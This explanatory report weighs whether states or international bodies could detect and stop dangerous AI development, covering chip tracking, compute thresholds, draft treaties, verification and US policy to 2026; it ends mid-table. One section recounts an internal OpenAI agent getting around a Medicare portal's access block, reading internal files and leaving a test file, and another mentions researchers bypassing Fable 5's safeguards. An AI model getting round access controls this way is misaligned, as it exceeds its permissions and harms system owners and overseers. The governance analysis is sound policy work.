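# Could Any Nation or International Body Detect and Prevent Dangerous AI Development Worldwide?

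## What would have to be detected and prevented

Artificial intelligence (AI) models are computer programs that learn most of their abilities from data instead of following rules written by a programmer. A handful of very large companies build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, 2024), a discussion paper from a Canadian think tank, describes two ways such models could do severe harm worldwide. One is weaponisation, in which people use AI to make pathogens or cyberweapons. The other is loss of control, in which autonomous systems become hard to understand, direct or switch off.

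Both dangers cross borders, so a government that regulates every company on its own soil can still suffer from a model trained elsewhere. This raises the question of whether any state, alliance or international body could find dangerous AI development anywhere in the world and stop it. Cass-Beggs and colleagues thought in 2024 that international efforts were not on track to do either. The difficulty depends first on what can be observed.

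### From the chip factory to the copied model

Developers make AI models from data, algorithms and compute, which is the computing power supplied by specialised chips in data centres. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) compares how easily these inputs can be controlled. Once data and algorithms are published, they are so easy to copy that taking down the original changes little. Chips are physical objects that outsiders can find, count and keep people from using, and a chip that one user occupies is unavailable to others. Most schemes for controlling AI worldwide therefore start with the chips and track where they go.

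Very few companies make the hardware for AI. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) tracks the three main components of an AI chip. Logic wafers carry the circuits that do the arithmetic, high-bandwidth memory holds data beside those circuits and feeds it in quickly, and advanced packaging joins the two on a thin layer of silicon wiring. TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, makes almost all the advanced logic and dominates the packaging. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the memory. A single Dutch company, ASML, builds the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) reports that each item on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's control list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in the AI supply chain have between one and three.

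Of these bottlenecks, advanced packaging would be a better place than wafer production for an inspector to count AI chips. The four leading American designers of AI chips took only about 11 per cent of the world's leading-edge logic wafers in 2024 and 2025, because phones and personal computers use the same wafers. But they took roughly 80 to 85 per cent of TSMC's advanced packaging, even after the company had expanded its capacity.

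*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) argues that an authority could track every new AI chip from fabrication through testing and packaging to installation, refuse transfers to places outside the scheme and, as a last resort, halt production. The study considers only the technical feasibility of hardware controls and sets aside law, commerce and sovereignty. Tracking new chips also would not cover the millions that manufacturers have already sold.

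Those chips sit in data centres. Training a frontier model takes many thousands of them wired together, with enough power and cooling to run them, and the buildings that house them are hard to overlook. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) identifies its sites from company announcements, building permits, satellite pictures and occasional drone or thermal images, without help from a spy service. Researchers disagree about how small a site can be and still stand out. A state with jurisdiction over the building can cut its electricity or seize the chips, while any other state can only observe the site and try to persuade or coerce someone else to act. Proposals for inspection therefore distinguish a declared data centre, whose operator has reported its existence and use to the checking authority, from a hidden one, whose operator should have reported it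 but did not.

A training run is the computation that turns data into a model. For the most capable systems, it lasts months and occupies a large part of a company's computing power, according to Belfield. From outside, a data centre looks much the same whether its chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions, and one site may do both at once. Instruments nearer the chips help distinguish these uses. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025) contains a draft treaty under which states would accept continuous checks at declared sites, including measurements of power, heat and network traffic. Scher and colleagues expect monitoring from the perimeter to yield "some clues" about the work inside. Interrupting a run is simpler than detecting one, because cutting the power stops it.

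The finished model is a file of numbers, called weights, that training has adjusted. Sastry and colleagues rate it low on detectability. The developer can secure the file, and a regulator can require tests before release. But a hacker or a disloyal employee can steal it, and some developers publish their weights. Anyone can download such an open-weight model, so nobody can recall it.

Running one copy of a trained model takes far less compute than training it did. Copies can therefore spread across machines that no one has any reason to watch, and Sastry and colleagues consider it extremely difficult to find out which computers hold them. They conclude that regulating the use of AI cannot be enough without also regulating its development.

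An authority has the most power to interrupt AI development at the chip factory, but at that stage it knows the least about what the chips will eventually be used to produce. By the time tests have shown that a model is dangerous, copies of the model file may already be in several countries.

### FLOP, chips and megawatts

Rules and measurements in this field use different units, which are often confused. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation by a computer, and the total number of FLOP in a training run measures the run's size. Belfield gives 2 × 10²¹ FLOP for GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and 2 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4, ten thousand times as many. Computing capacity is measured in H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* defines one H100-equivalent as the peak performance of a single H100, a data-centre chip from the American company Nvidia. Megawatts (MW) measure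 the power a site draws.

Koopmanschap and Barten reckon with about one kilowatt per H100-equivalent:

10,000 H100-equivalents × 1 kW = 10,000 kW = 10 MW

By the same rule, 100,000 H100-equivalents would draw 100 MW, but large sites can draw more, roughly 130 to 150 MW for that number. Both ends of that range come from Colossus, a data centre in Memphis. According to Epoch AI's web page *Power & grid demand*, its first phase draws 150 MW for 100,000 H100-equivalents, and its third draws 352 MW for 275,796, or about 128 MW per 100,000. Cooling and other overhead probably explain most of the power above 100 MW, since Epoch AI finds that they add 20 to 50 per cent to the load of the computing equipment.

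| Site | H100-equivalents | Power | Power per H100-equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-of-thumb site | 10,000 | 10 MW | 1.0 kW |
| Colossus, phase 1 | 100,000 | 150 MW | 1.5 kW |
| Colossus, phase 2 | 200,000 | 280 MW | 1.4 kW |
| Colossus, phase 3 | 275,796 | 352 MW | 1.3 kW |
| Stargate Abilene, November 2026 | about 1,000,000 | 824 MW (computing equipment only) | 0.8 kW |

Stargate Abilene, a Texas site that OpenAI uses, has newer chips, which do more work per watt. As chips improve, a limit in megawatts would allow more computing every year unless somebody kept lowering it.

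The FLOP used in a training run depends on how long the chips work as well as how many there are. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision common in training. If a developer achieves 40 per cent of that peak, 10,000 of these chips deliver 4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP a second. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP, a size at which several governments have considered extra scrutiny, then takes 2.5 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 290 days. With 100,000 chips it takes 29 days. Satellite images and electricity readings can only help estimate a data centre's size, so an inspector checking compliance with a FLOP limit on training runs also has to know how long the chips have been working, and on what.

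The world's AI computing capacity passed 15 million H100-equivalents by January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). The size of the largest single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, by Epoch AI's count. In November 2026 the largest was Amazon's New Carlisle campus, which it runs for the AI company Anthropic. The computing equipment there could draw about 1,037 MW, more than the average demand of San Diego.

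### Two meanings of "uncontained"

"Uncontained AI development" can mean development that no outside authority can detect and stop, such as work in a hidden data centre, even if the model obeys its developer perfectly. It can also mean that an AI system acts beyond its own developer's control, which can happen even at a company well known to regulators.

A case from 2026 involved both. OpenAI was using an internal AI agent, a model that carries out tasks in many steps with tools such as a web browser, to research medical spending. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails that a minister tabled in the Australian parliament. Early on 19 June, Australian time, the agent failed to get non-public data from one government institute and turned to a statistics portal of Medicare,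 the country's public health insurance scheme. The portal blocked its access to certain information. The agent got around the block, read parts of internal program files and left a small test file on the server. OpenAI later said it had found no evidence of access to patient records.

OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after retrospectively reviewing "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". The company emailed the Australian government on 10 September, 83 days after the breach. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

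During those twelve weeks the episode was uncontained in both senses, because the agent had done something OpenAI did not intend and no Australian authority knew about it. The case is limited as evidence about worldwide control, since the harm was slight, the developer was a well-known firm that came forward on its own, and no hidden data centres were involved. But it shows a gap in any scheme that relies on hardware alone, because an inspector with a perfect count of OpenAI's chips would have had no reason to suspect anything that morning.

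### Four tasks, not one

To detect and prevent dangerous AI development, an authority would have to set a rule, notice a breach, judge it, and stop it in time. It might manage some of these tasks and fail at the rest.

Setting the rule is hard because developers often learn what a model can do only after they have trained it. Most schemes therefore use a compute threshold, an amount of compute above which a rule applies, as a very rough proxy for danger. Among the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, the level above which training would be forbidden ranges from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousandfold spread. Until recently, hardly any rules covered the conduct of agents. According to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*, OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged to the Australian parliament that they could choose whether to tell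 the government about such a breach. The government now plans to make reporting compulsory, with a regulator and penalties, in a bill due in 2027.

Detecting a breach requires verification, which means checking that a party keeps to an agreed rule even if it tries to hide violations. Australia had no such check on OpenAI, and its own defences did not detect the intrusion. Albanese promised that the investigation would examine why, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

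Someone then has to decide what the evidence means. OpenAI's email went to an inbox for tips from the public, where nobody noticed it until the following afternoon. Security staff confirmed the weakness on 15 September, and the prime minister's office heard of it nine days after the email. These delays occurred even though the responsible company had provided its own account. Rival states would have less evidence about each other and would be less forthcoming. A foreign data centre that draws 150 MW may be training a forbidden model or serving ordinary customers, and its government will say it is serving customers in either case.

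Enforcement, which means preventing, halting or punishing a violation, is the last step and has received the least technical study. Koopmanschap and Barten end their analysis at detection and leave open who would respond, and how. The time available to respond varies widely. An authority has weeks or months to act on a frontier training run if it learns of the run near the start, but the agent in the Medicare case needed only about an hour for what it did. Once a model's weights have been copied outside the developer's facilities, an authority can punish the developer but can no longer retrieve the model.

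There are four views on who could do all this. Supporters of an international agreement believe states could jointly limit dangerous training, declare their data centres and admit inspectors. Others would rely on the United States and its allies, whose companies control the supply of advanced chips and could withhold them from anyone who refused oversight. A third group looks to the European Union, whose AI Act of 2024 might become the global standard if companies applied it everywhere or other countries copied it. Sceptics think no authority could do it, because rivals will not submit to one another and the means of building dangerous AI will become too cheap and widespread to police.

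## The case for an international agreement with inspections

Supporters of an international agreement argue that no country can make itself safe by halting dangerous AI development on its own. Scher and colleagues make this case in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty with commentary from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian research group. They estimate that if American companies alone paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped but let everyone else continue, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. They mainly fear superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at every cognitive task, which they think nobody could control with today's methods.

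Governments could want to limit AI development even if they do not fear a catastrophe such as human extinction. Scher and colleagues point out that a halt would also slow the misuse of AI, mass unemployment and military instability. Fear of a catastrophe is also common in the field. In a 2023 survey that they cite, 38 per cent of respondents at leading AI conferences saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at all tasks.

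A limit would cover most of the hardware if just a few governments agreed to it. The United States has 75 per cent of the computing power of the world's top 500 AI supercomputers and China has 15 per cent, according to a UN report described in The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026). Scher and colleagues expect the two countries together to bring in nearly all the others by offering security and access to AI infrastructure and, where that fails, by imposing economic sanctions.

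Rivals have also accepted arms limits and inspections before. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the United States and other naval powers declared their largest warships and scrapped dozens of them. START I, a 1991 treaty, obliged Washington and Moscow to phase out more than four thousand nuclear warheads each, and inspectors made hundreds of visits in its first few years. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) monitors more than 700 declared nuclear facilities. Some of these are in Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips. China disputes Taiwan's status, and Taiwan is not a party to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it admits IAEA inspectors under a three-way arrangement with the agency and the United States. Scher and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for AI.

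These precedents show that governments will sometimes accept intrusive checks, but as Scher and colleagues acknowledge, that does not mean the checks will work for AI. India, Pakistan and Israel acquired nuclear weapons outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea did so after leaving it. Scher and colleagues consider a single superintelligence as dangerous as a full-scale nuclear war, so by their own reasoning an AI treaty would need a better record than the nuclear one.

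Governments and companies have also resisted inspections. Belfield writes that Soviet objections to on-site visits held up arms control for much of the Cold War. In the 1990s the American pharmaceutical industry lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention to protect its trade secrets, a motive AI companies would share.

### What the draft agreement would require

The parties would promise not to develop superintelligence and to prevent anyone under their jurisdiction from doing so. Like most schemes, the draft relies on compute thresholds. It would treat anyone who exceeded them without permission as trying to build superintelligence, whatever their purpose.

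Developers could train models with less than 10²² FLOP without telling anyone. For a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, the government would have to notify the treaty's technical body beforehand and give its staff access to the training code, the data and an estimate of the compute. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing. They would check that the developer used only methods on an approved list. Once training began, the technical body could ask for copies of the unfinished model and order a pause if the model showed worrying abilities.

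The draft forbids training above 10²⁴ FLOP, although the technical body could make exceptions for uses it considers safe, such as self-driving cars and medicine. It sets a lower limit of 10²³ FLOP on post-training, the further training of an existing model (often called fine-tuning). By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and many had published the weights. No treaty could recall those weights, but a limit on post-training could restrict how far anyone improved the models.

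To apply these limits, inspectors would have to know where the chips are. Within 120 days of the treaty's entry into force, each government would have to find every cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100s, move it into a declared facility and register the chips. It would then have to:

- update the register at least every 90 days
- give 14 days' notice before moving any chips, and wait for approval
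- destroy old or broken chips only under supervision.

Chips in declared facilities could keep running existing models under monitoring. Scher and colleagues reject tracking only new chips, which would be easier, because the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, even if they are a small share of the world total.

Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so very few private individuals would have to register. But a single NVL72, a large Nvidia server, exceeds the limit, so the treaty would apply to many universities and smaller companies.

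The limit on clusters supports the limits on training. An H100 can perform up to 989 × 10¹² operations a second, so the largest cluster that an owner could keep unregistered would deliver:

16 × 989 × 10¹² ≈ 1.6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second

At that peak rate, a run of 10²² FLOP takes about a week and a run of 10²⁴ FLOP about two years. At a more realistic 40 per cent of peak, they take 18 days and five years. An unregistered cluster could therefore reach the level at which monitoring starts within weeks, but it would take years to break the ban.

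An Executive Council, initially made up of only the United States and China, would govern the treaty. It would decide by consensus, and each member could veto the technical body's decisions. The council would appoint the technical body's Director-General for four years. In an emergency, the Director-General could tighten a limit alone, but only for thirty days. This design assures both countries that nobody can outvote them. But the council would also have to approve challenge inspections, which are visits to suspected sites, so either country might block a visit to its own territory. Scher and colleagues partly compensate by leaving both countries free to gather intelligence on each other.

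The draft restricts research as well as computing. Better algorithms have cut the operations needed to reach a given level of ability by a factor of three each year, according to an estimate that Scher and colleagues use. After four more years at that rate, a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP would produce a model as capable as one that now takes 81 times as much computing. Parties would therefore have to ban research that advances general AI or makes violations harder to detect. Scher and colleagues call such bans "normally a bad idea" but see no alternative. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, few enough for governments to check through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work. The research ban is the least convincing part of the scheme because inspectors cannot count ideas the way they count chips.

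The limits also do little about models that already exist. The draft's training limits would not have stopped the agent in the Medicare case, which had already finished training. Scher and colleagues accept that controlling the use of dangerous models would take more invasive measures, and they want governments to act before such models exist. In November 2025 they judged their plan technically sufficient if governments adopted it at once, but acknowledged that the political will was missing. Each year of delay means more chips to find and more models that the limits do not cover.

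### Why the thresholds differ

Other proposals and laws set their thresholds much higher. The last column of the table shows how long a run of each size would take on 100,000 H100s operating at 40 per cent of their peak rate.

| Threshold (FLOP) | Source | What applies above it | Time on 100,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² | Scher and colleagues | Advance approval and monitoring | 4 minutes |
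| 10²³ | Scher and colleagues | Ban on post-training | 42 minutes |
| 10²⁴ | Scher and colleagues | Ban on training | 7 hours |
| 10²⁵ | EU AI Act | Extra duties for the developer | 3 days |
| 10²⁶ | Belfield | Notification, risk assessment and tests | 29 days |
| 10²⁷ | Highest ban among the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare | Ban on training | 290 days |

The numbers differ partly because the rules have different purposes. Belfield wants frontier development to continue under supervision, and so favours a threshold that only a few companies cross once or twice a year and that rises as models grow. Scher and colleagues want it to stop, and their ban would start slightly below the roughly 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP used to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model that was near the state of the art in August 2025.

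Nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model needs, and the proposals also differ in how they treat this uncertainty. Scher and colleagues think setting the limit too high could be fatal, while setting it too low would only prevent some useful products, so they leave a wide margin for better algorithms. They describe their figures as guesses that need further study. A regulator who considers catastrophe unlikely would give more weight to the lost products and choose a higher limit.

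A low threshold also makes enforcement harder. The first phase of the Colossus data centre, with 100,000 H100-equivalents, could complete a forbidden run of 10²⁴ FLOP in a working day. No authority could learn of such a run from outside and intervene in time, so a ban at that level depends on inspectors who already monitor the chips continuously. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP would take the same data centre months, which would give an authority time to react.

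### How much could states verify?

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) examines whether governments could check each other's compliance with such agreements. Harack and colleagues compare the problem to the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by cheating, whatever the other does, so both cheat and end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Reliable checks can make cooperation possible. For example, new ways of verifying missiles helped the United States and the Soviet Union conclude their 1987 treaty on intermediate-range nuclear forces.

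To avoid overstating what is possible, Harack and colleagues made four pessimistic assumptions:

- Developers can spread the training of a large model over many small data centres with little loss of efficiency.
- Algorithms may improve fast.
- Armies and intelligence services will use AI for secret work.
- A treaty may have to cover even that secret work.

They still found that states could verify many AI agreements without speculative new technology. Preparing to verify rules on the training and use of AI in data centres would take a few years of serious effort. One scheme would need special checking devices in the data centres and a separate facility that both sides trusted to analyse confidential information without revealing it.

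Harack and colleagues' second finding is that detailed rules for AI in mobile devices, especially weapons, face technical limits and severe political resistance. They expect only limited verification even after five years of work. Their third finding is that governments can improve the prospects for later treaties by funding research and adjusting their policies now, which would make checks cheaper and less likely to expose secrets.

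In July 2025 Harack and colleagues judged that states could not yet verify rules on data-centre computing and would need a few years to prepare. Scher and colleagues want the draft treaty to bring such rules into force sooner. Aaron Scher is an author of both works, and the two positions are compatible because they rely on different methods. Harack and colleagues looked for methods that would protect the secrets of companies and armies. The draft treaty allows cruder ones, with inspectors beside the machines and the option of keeping chips switched off if no safe use can be confirmed, so governments willing to expose more of their secrets could start earlier.

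### An atomic agency and a non-proliferation treaty for AI

Belfield proposes a more gradual route, using two institutions modelled on nuclear ones. The first, an International AI Agency, would write safety standards, monitor compliance and spread the benefits of AI, as the IAEA does for nuclear technology. Countries without frontier AI companies would have a reason to join, because membership could bring them skills and computing infrastructure.

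The agency would grow out of work that governments have already begun. National institutes would test new models and agree on methods, and governments would turn those methods into common standards at international summits. The agency would first check companies' published information against the standards, then try remote monitoring, and finally send auditors into the largest data centres. Belfield expects this to take years or decades. The IAEA agreed its model for inspections only in the early 1970s, thirteen years after it was founded.

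The second institution, a Secure Chips Agreement, would put pressure on countries to meet the agency's standards. The Non-Proliferation Treaty restricts exports of nuclear material to countries that do not comply with the IAEA's safeguards. Belfield would similarly bar countries that did not meet the agency's standards from importing large quantities of the most advanced AI chips. Stockpiling would help such countries only briefly, because new generations soon make old chips uncompetitive. The scheme would begin with a registry of individual chips, which could be built from the reports of six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. Random audits and security features inside the chips would follow, and the import ban would come last.

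Critics of the IAEA comparison say that governments agreed on the nuclear danger in 1957 but do not agree on the danger from AI, and that software, unlike uranium, is intangible. Belfield answers that tests of new models will produce the missing evidence of danger and that frontier training needs enormous physical facilities. The point about facilities applies to training but not to finished models. Belfield concedes that the case would weaken if better algorithms or distributed training made large sites unnecessary.

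The sharpest disagreement with Scher and colleagues is over China, which they would make one of the two governments in charge. Belfield thinks an agency of American allies without China is more likely, because of the general hostility between the United States and China, Chinese anger at American chip controls, and Western fear of espionage. Such an agency would be easier to found, but its inspectors would have no access to China, which has the second-largest share of AI computing power.

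### What international bodies can do today

No existing international body has powers like those in either proposal. *Global Governance of AI*, a survey by the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, found no initiative that provided compliance mechanisms or an emergency response. The survey predates the work of the newest bodies, but none of them provides either.

The United Nations' scientific panel on AI first met on 3 March 2026, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. Its 40 members, from 37 countries, serve for three years independently of any government or company, and assess the evidence on AI for governments. In July 2026 the panel warned in a preliminary report that few methods exist for controlling highly autonomous systems and that most countries lack the expertise to assess the most capable models. A fuller report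 is due in 2027, according to The Standard's *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI*. The panel cannot enter a data centre, demand a company's records or penalise anyone.

The panel's findings feed into the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum for member states. The General Assembly convened the Dialogue's first session in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The subjects went far beyond dangerous development. Iran, for instance, proposed a regional AI academy and a fund for start-ups, according to the Tehran Times article *Iran becomes a founding member of WAICO*. The Dialogue can help governments find common ground, but it has no power to inspect, compel or sanction.

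The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which links government bodies that test advanced models, has more technical expertise. Belfield lists its members in 2024 as the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, France, Germany, Italy and the EU's AI Office. The network first met in November 2024 to coordinate research and testing. If a company gives an institute access to a model, the institute might learn of a dangerous ability before the public does. But the network itself has no power to demand access or impose a penalty, so any such power comes from national or EU law.

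The newest body is the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China proposed in 2025. Twenty-nine countries, including Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan and Kazakhstan, signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). By August it had 38 founding states, none from the G7 or the EU. China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026), and Russia's government accepted it later that month.

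WAICO's stated aims include safe AI, but its planned work is mostly training, joint projects and common technical standards. Sytnik describes the text of the agreement in *Интеллектуальное большинство*, a column in the Russian newspaper Kommersant. The organisation deals only with civilian AI, so it would not cover a military programme. Its permanent organs are a council and a secretariat, and it has no inspectorate or standing body of independent scientists. Members settle disputes by consultation, without compulsory arbitration. Sytnik mentions no power to inspect a member's data centres or punish a violation. The Business Times' *The real purpose of Waico, China’s AI club* argues that WAICO can shape how countries use AI even without formal authority.

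These memberships split the countries that an inspection treaty would have to include. The network brought together the United States and its allies but not China, while WAICO has China and Russia but no major Western power. The division may deepen because, according to Sytnik, Washington has drafted a warning that countries which join a rival Chinese system could lose their place in Pax Silica, an American-led coalition on AI and chip supply chains. This could affect Kazakhstan, which belongs to both.

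In November 2026 China's ambassador in Washington called on the United States to join WAICO, according to UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico ahead of APEC summit*. Joining would not by itself produce the treaty that Scher and colleagues propose. Their draft gives both the United States and China a veto, but the United States would have none in WAICO, where each member has one vote and a two-thirds majority decides when consensus fails.

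## The case for control by the United States and its allies

Supporters of an American-led approach think it can start without China's agreement, which the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues requires. The United States could regulate the leading developers, which are American, under its own law. Together with the allies whose firms help make advanced chips, it could deny chips to anyone abroad who would not accept similar rules.

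American companies lead in frontier AI, but their lead may be short. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* credits OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind with a clear lead, but names DeepSeek and Moonshot AI among the Chinese companies that also build frontier models. David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, rates the lead more highly, telling Anthropic and OpenAI in a post quoted in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026) that they had "a duopoly on frontier intelligence". But if a Chinese company could catch up in about six months, as Scher and colleagues estimate, limits on American companies alone would not work for long, and preventing dangerous development would then depend on controlling chips.

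Supporters of this approach have different aims. Ojha, in *Dario's Treebeard Problem*, summarises the plan of Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as a coalition of democracies that would coordinate chip access, export controls and safety standards. Safety advocates had previously focused on milder measures such as transparency laws and chip controls, which Amodei now calls "not enough". Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, written for the American think tank Institute for Progress, want to extend the lead over China to gain time for managing the risks and to strengthen Washington's negotiating position. They would also develop technology to verify agreements between parties that distrust each other, so American control would be a step towards a treaty. Belfield's proposed ban on chip imports would use the same advantage more directly.

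The Trump administration has another aim, which is to keep the United States ahead in AI. An executive order of July 2025, reproduced in George Mason University's *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack, Executive Order 14320* (2025), calls for the worldwide adoption of American AI technology, standards and governance models, partly to secure "continued technological dominance". Trump has rejected calls for a slowdown because he wants to keep the lead over China, according to Business Standard. Control by the United States and its allies therefore relies on a government that would have to hold back its own companies, which would work against its main aim.

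### What Washington has made its own developers do

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which created a voluntary scheme for giving the government early access to new models. Under the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests of models' hacking abilities to decide which count as "covered frontier models". Developers can give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, but Trump put off signing it after industry and Sacks objected, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*.

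The order does not require developers to take part, and it expressly rules out a mandatory licence for developing or releasing models. Just Security, a legal journal, points out that the order cites no statute that would permit compulsory licensing, and that courts would quickly have blocked an attempt to impose it.

The tests cover only hacking, so a model that could help someone design a pathogen would not qualify unless it was also good at hacking. A larger gap is that officials might never see a model that a company kept for its own use. Developers may consult the government about a model still under development, but the 30 days are counted back from its release to partners.

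On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used a much stronger power, export controls. It ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic reportedly had as little as ninety minutes to comply, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*. The company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone that evening.

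Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to perform cybersecurity tasks it was supposed to refuse. Anthropic answered that other models on the market could do the same tasks, and more than a hundred cybersecurity leaders made the same point in an open letter. On 1 July Anthropic restored worldwide access to Fable 5. To get the controls lifted, it had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and coordinate with the government on future models. Mythos 5 remained available only to approved American organisations.

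This order was binding, and it shows that the US government can cut off access to an American model worldwide in a single evening. But it restricted the use of two finished models and put no limit on training. The government also had no published criterion for acting. The Atlantic Council adds that export controls usually target a defined purpose, such as developing a weapon, and that they are a poor fit for a service already offered to the public. Citizens of allied countries lost access along with everyone else, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that allies would share control.

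Two weeks later OpenAI was ready to release GPT-5.6, but at the government's request it gave access only to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with officials. OpenAI said it did not believe such a process "should become the long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026). The administration approved a broad launch on about 8 July.

Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, an October article for the legal website Lawfare, calls the result a de facto licensing system. Conner's earlier article for the Center for American Progress gave the reasons. No single step created a licence, but officials now decide what standards a new model must meet, who gets it early and when the public may have it. After what happened to Anthropic, other companies are unlikely to treat a request as optional. FAI, a think tank on the political right, had reached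 much the same conclusion in June in *What Should Be Done* (2026).

This is a convincing account of how companies released models that summer, since OpenAI waited for an approval that no law required. But this kind of licensing is fragile, because it works only as long as companies would rather comply than sue, and the next president could drop it.

Outsiders also cannot tell how early access works, because the administration completed the detailed framework in August but did not publish it. On 9 September a group of organisations asked Trump to publish it, in ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026). Conner lists what was still unclear in October, including which models the framework covers and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does prevent sharing, America's allies could not test the models they are supposed to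 help control.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being Trump's new name for AI. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip designer Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of controls that each company should have:

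1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and should keep models from breaking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls again.
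4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of them and oversees the repairs.

The Accord covers more of the development process than the June orders, because its controls apply during training and do not depend on a planned release or a particular hacking ability. If companies followed it fully, an outsider would regularly check their work before the public saw a model. But it creates no legal duty. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies should police themselves. The Accord does not appoint an auditor or prescribe a testing method, as Business Standard notes, so each company can choose who examines it and how.

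In Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former official of the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which reviews foreign investments for security risks, compares the Accord with the agreements that the committee negotiates. By law, those agreements must be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable. In the Accord, the companies "believe" that each "should" adopt the four layers, and nobody can prove that a company has violated a statement of belief. The companies use the firmer word "will" only when they promise to meet regularly and work on standards. The former official also objects that the text does not change the companies' commercial reasons to keep pushing ahead.

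In 2026, the federal government had a binding order that covered only finished models and a nonbinding agreement on training. To stop a dangerous training run at an unwilling American company, it would need a new law or a bold interpretation of an existing one.

### One state law and several federal bills

California has gone further than Congress with its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect on 1 January 2026 and applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also summarize for the state their assessments of catastrophic risk from models used only inside the company. All covered developers must report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days, and the law protects employee whistleblowers.

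SB 53 therefore covers some of what happens before release, but its enforcement is weak. California cannot use it to stop a training run or block a model, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, or 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for a company just above the $500 million threshold.

Congress may also override parts of SB 53. In March 2026, the White House proposed that federal law displace state AI laws (AGORA, *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026*, 2026). A draft bill from June would have suspended state rules on model development for three years, while borrowing from the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois (Hendrix, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, 2026). Congress has passed neither, so SB 53 still applies.

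| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Effect on training |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | In force | Reporting duties, but no power to stop a run |
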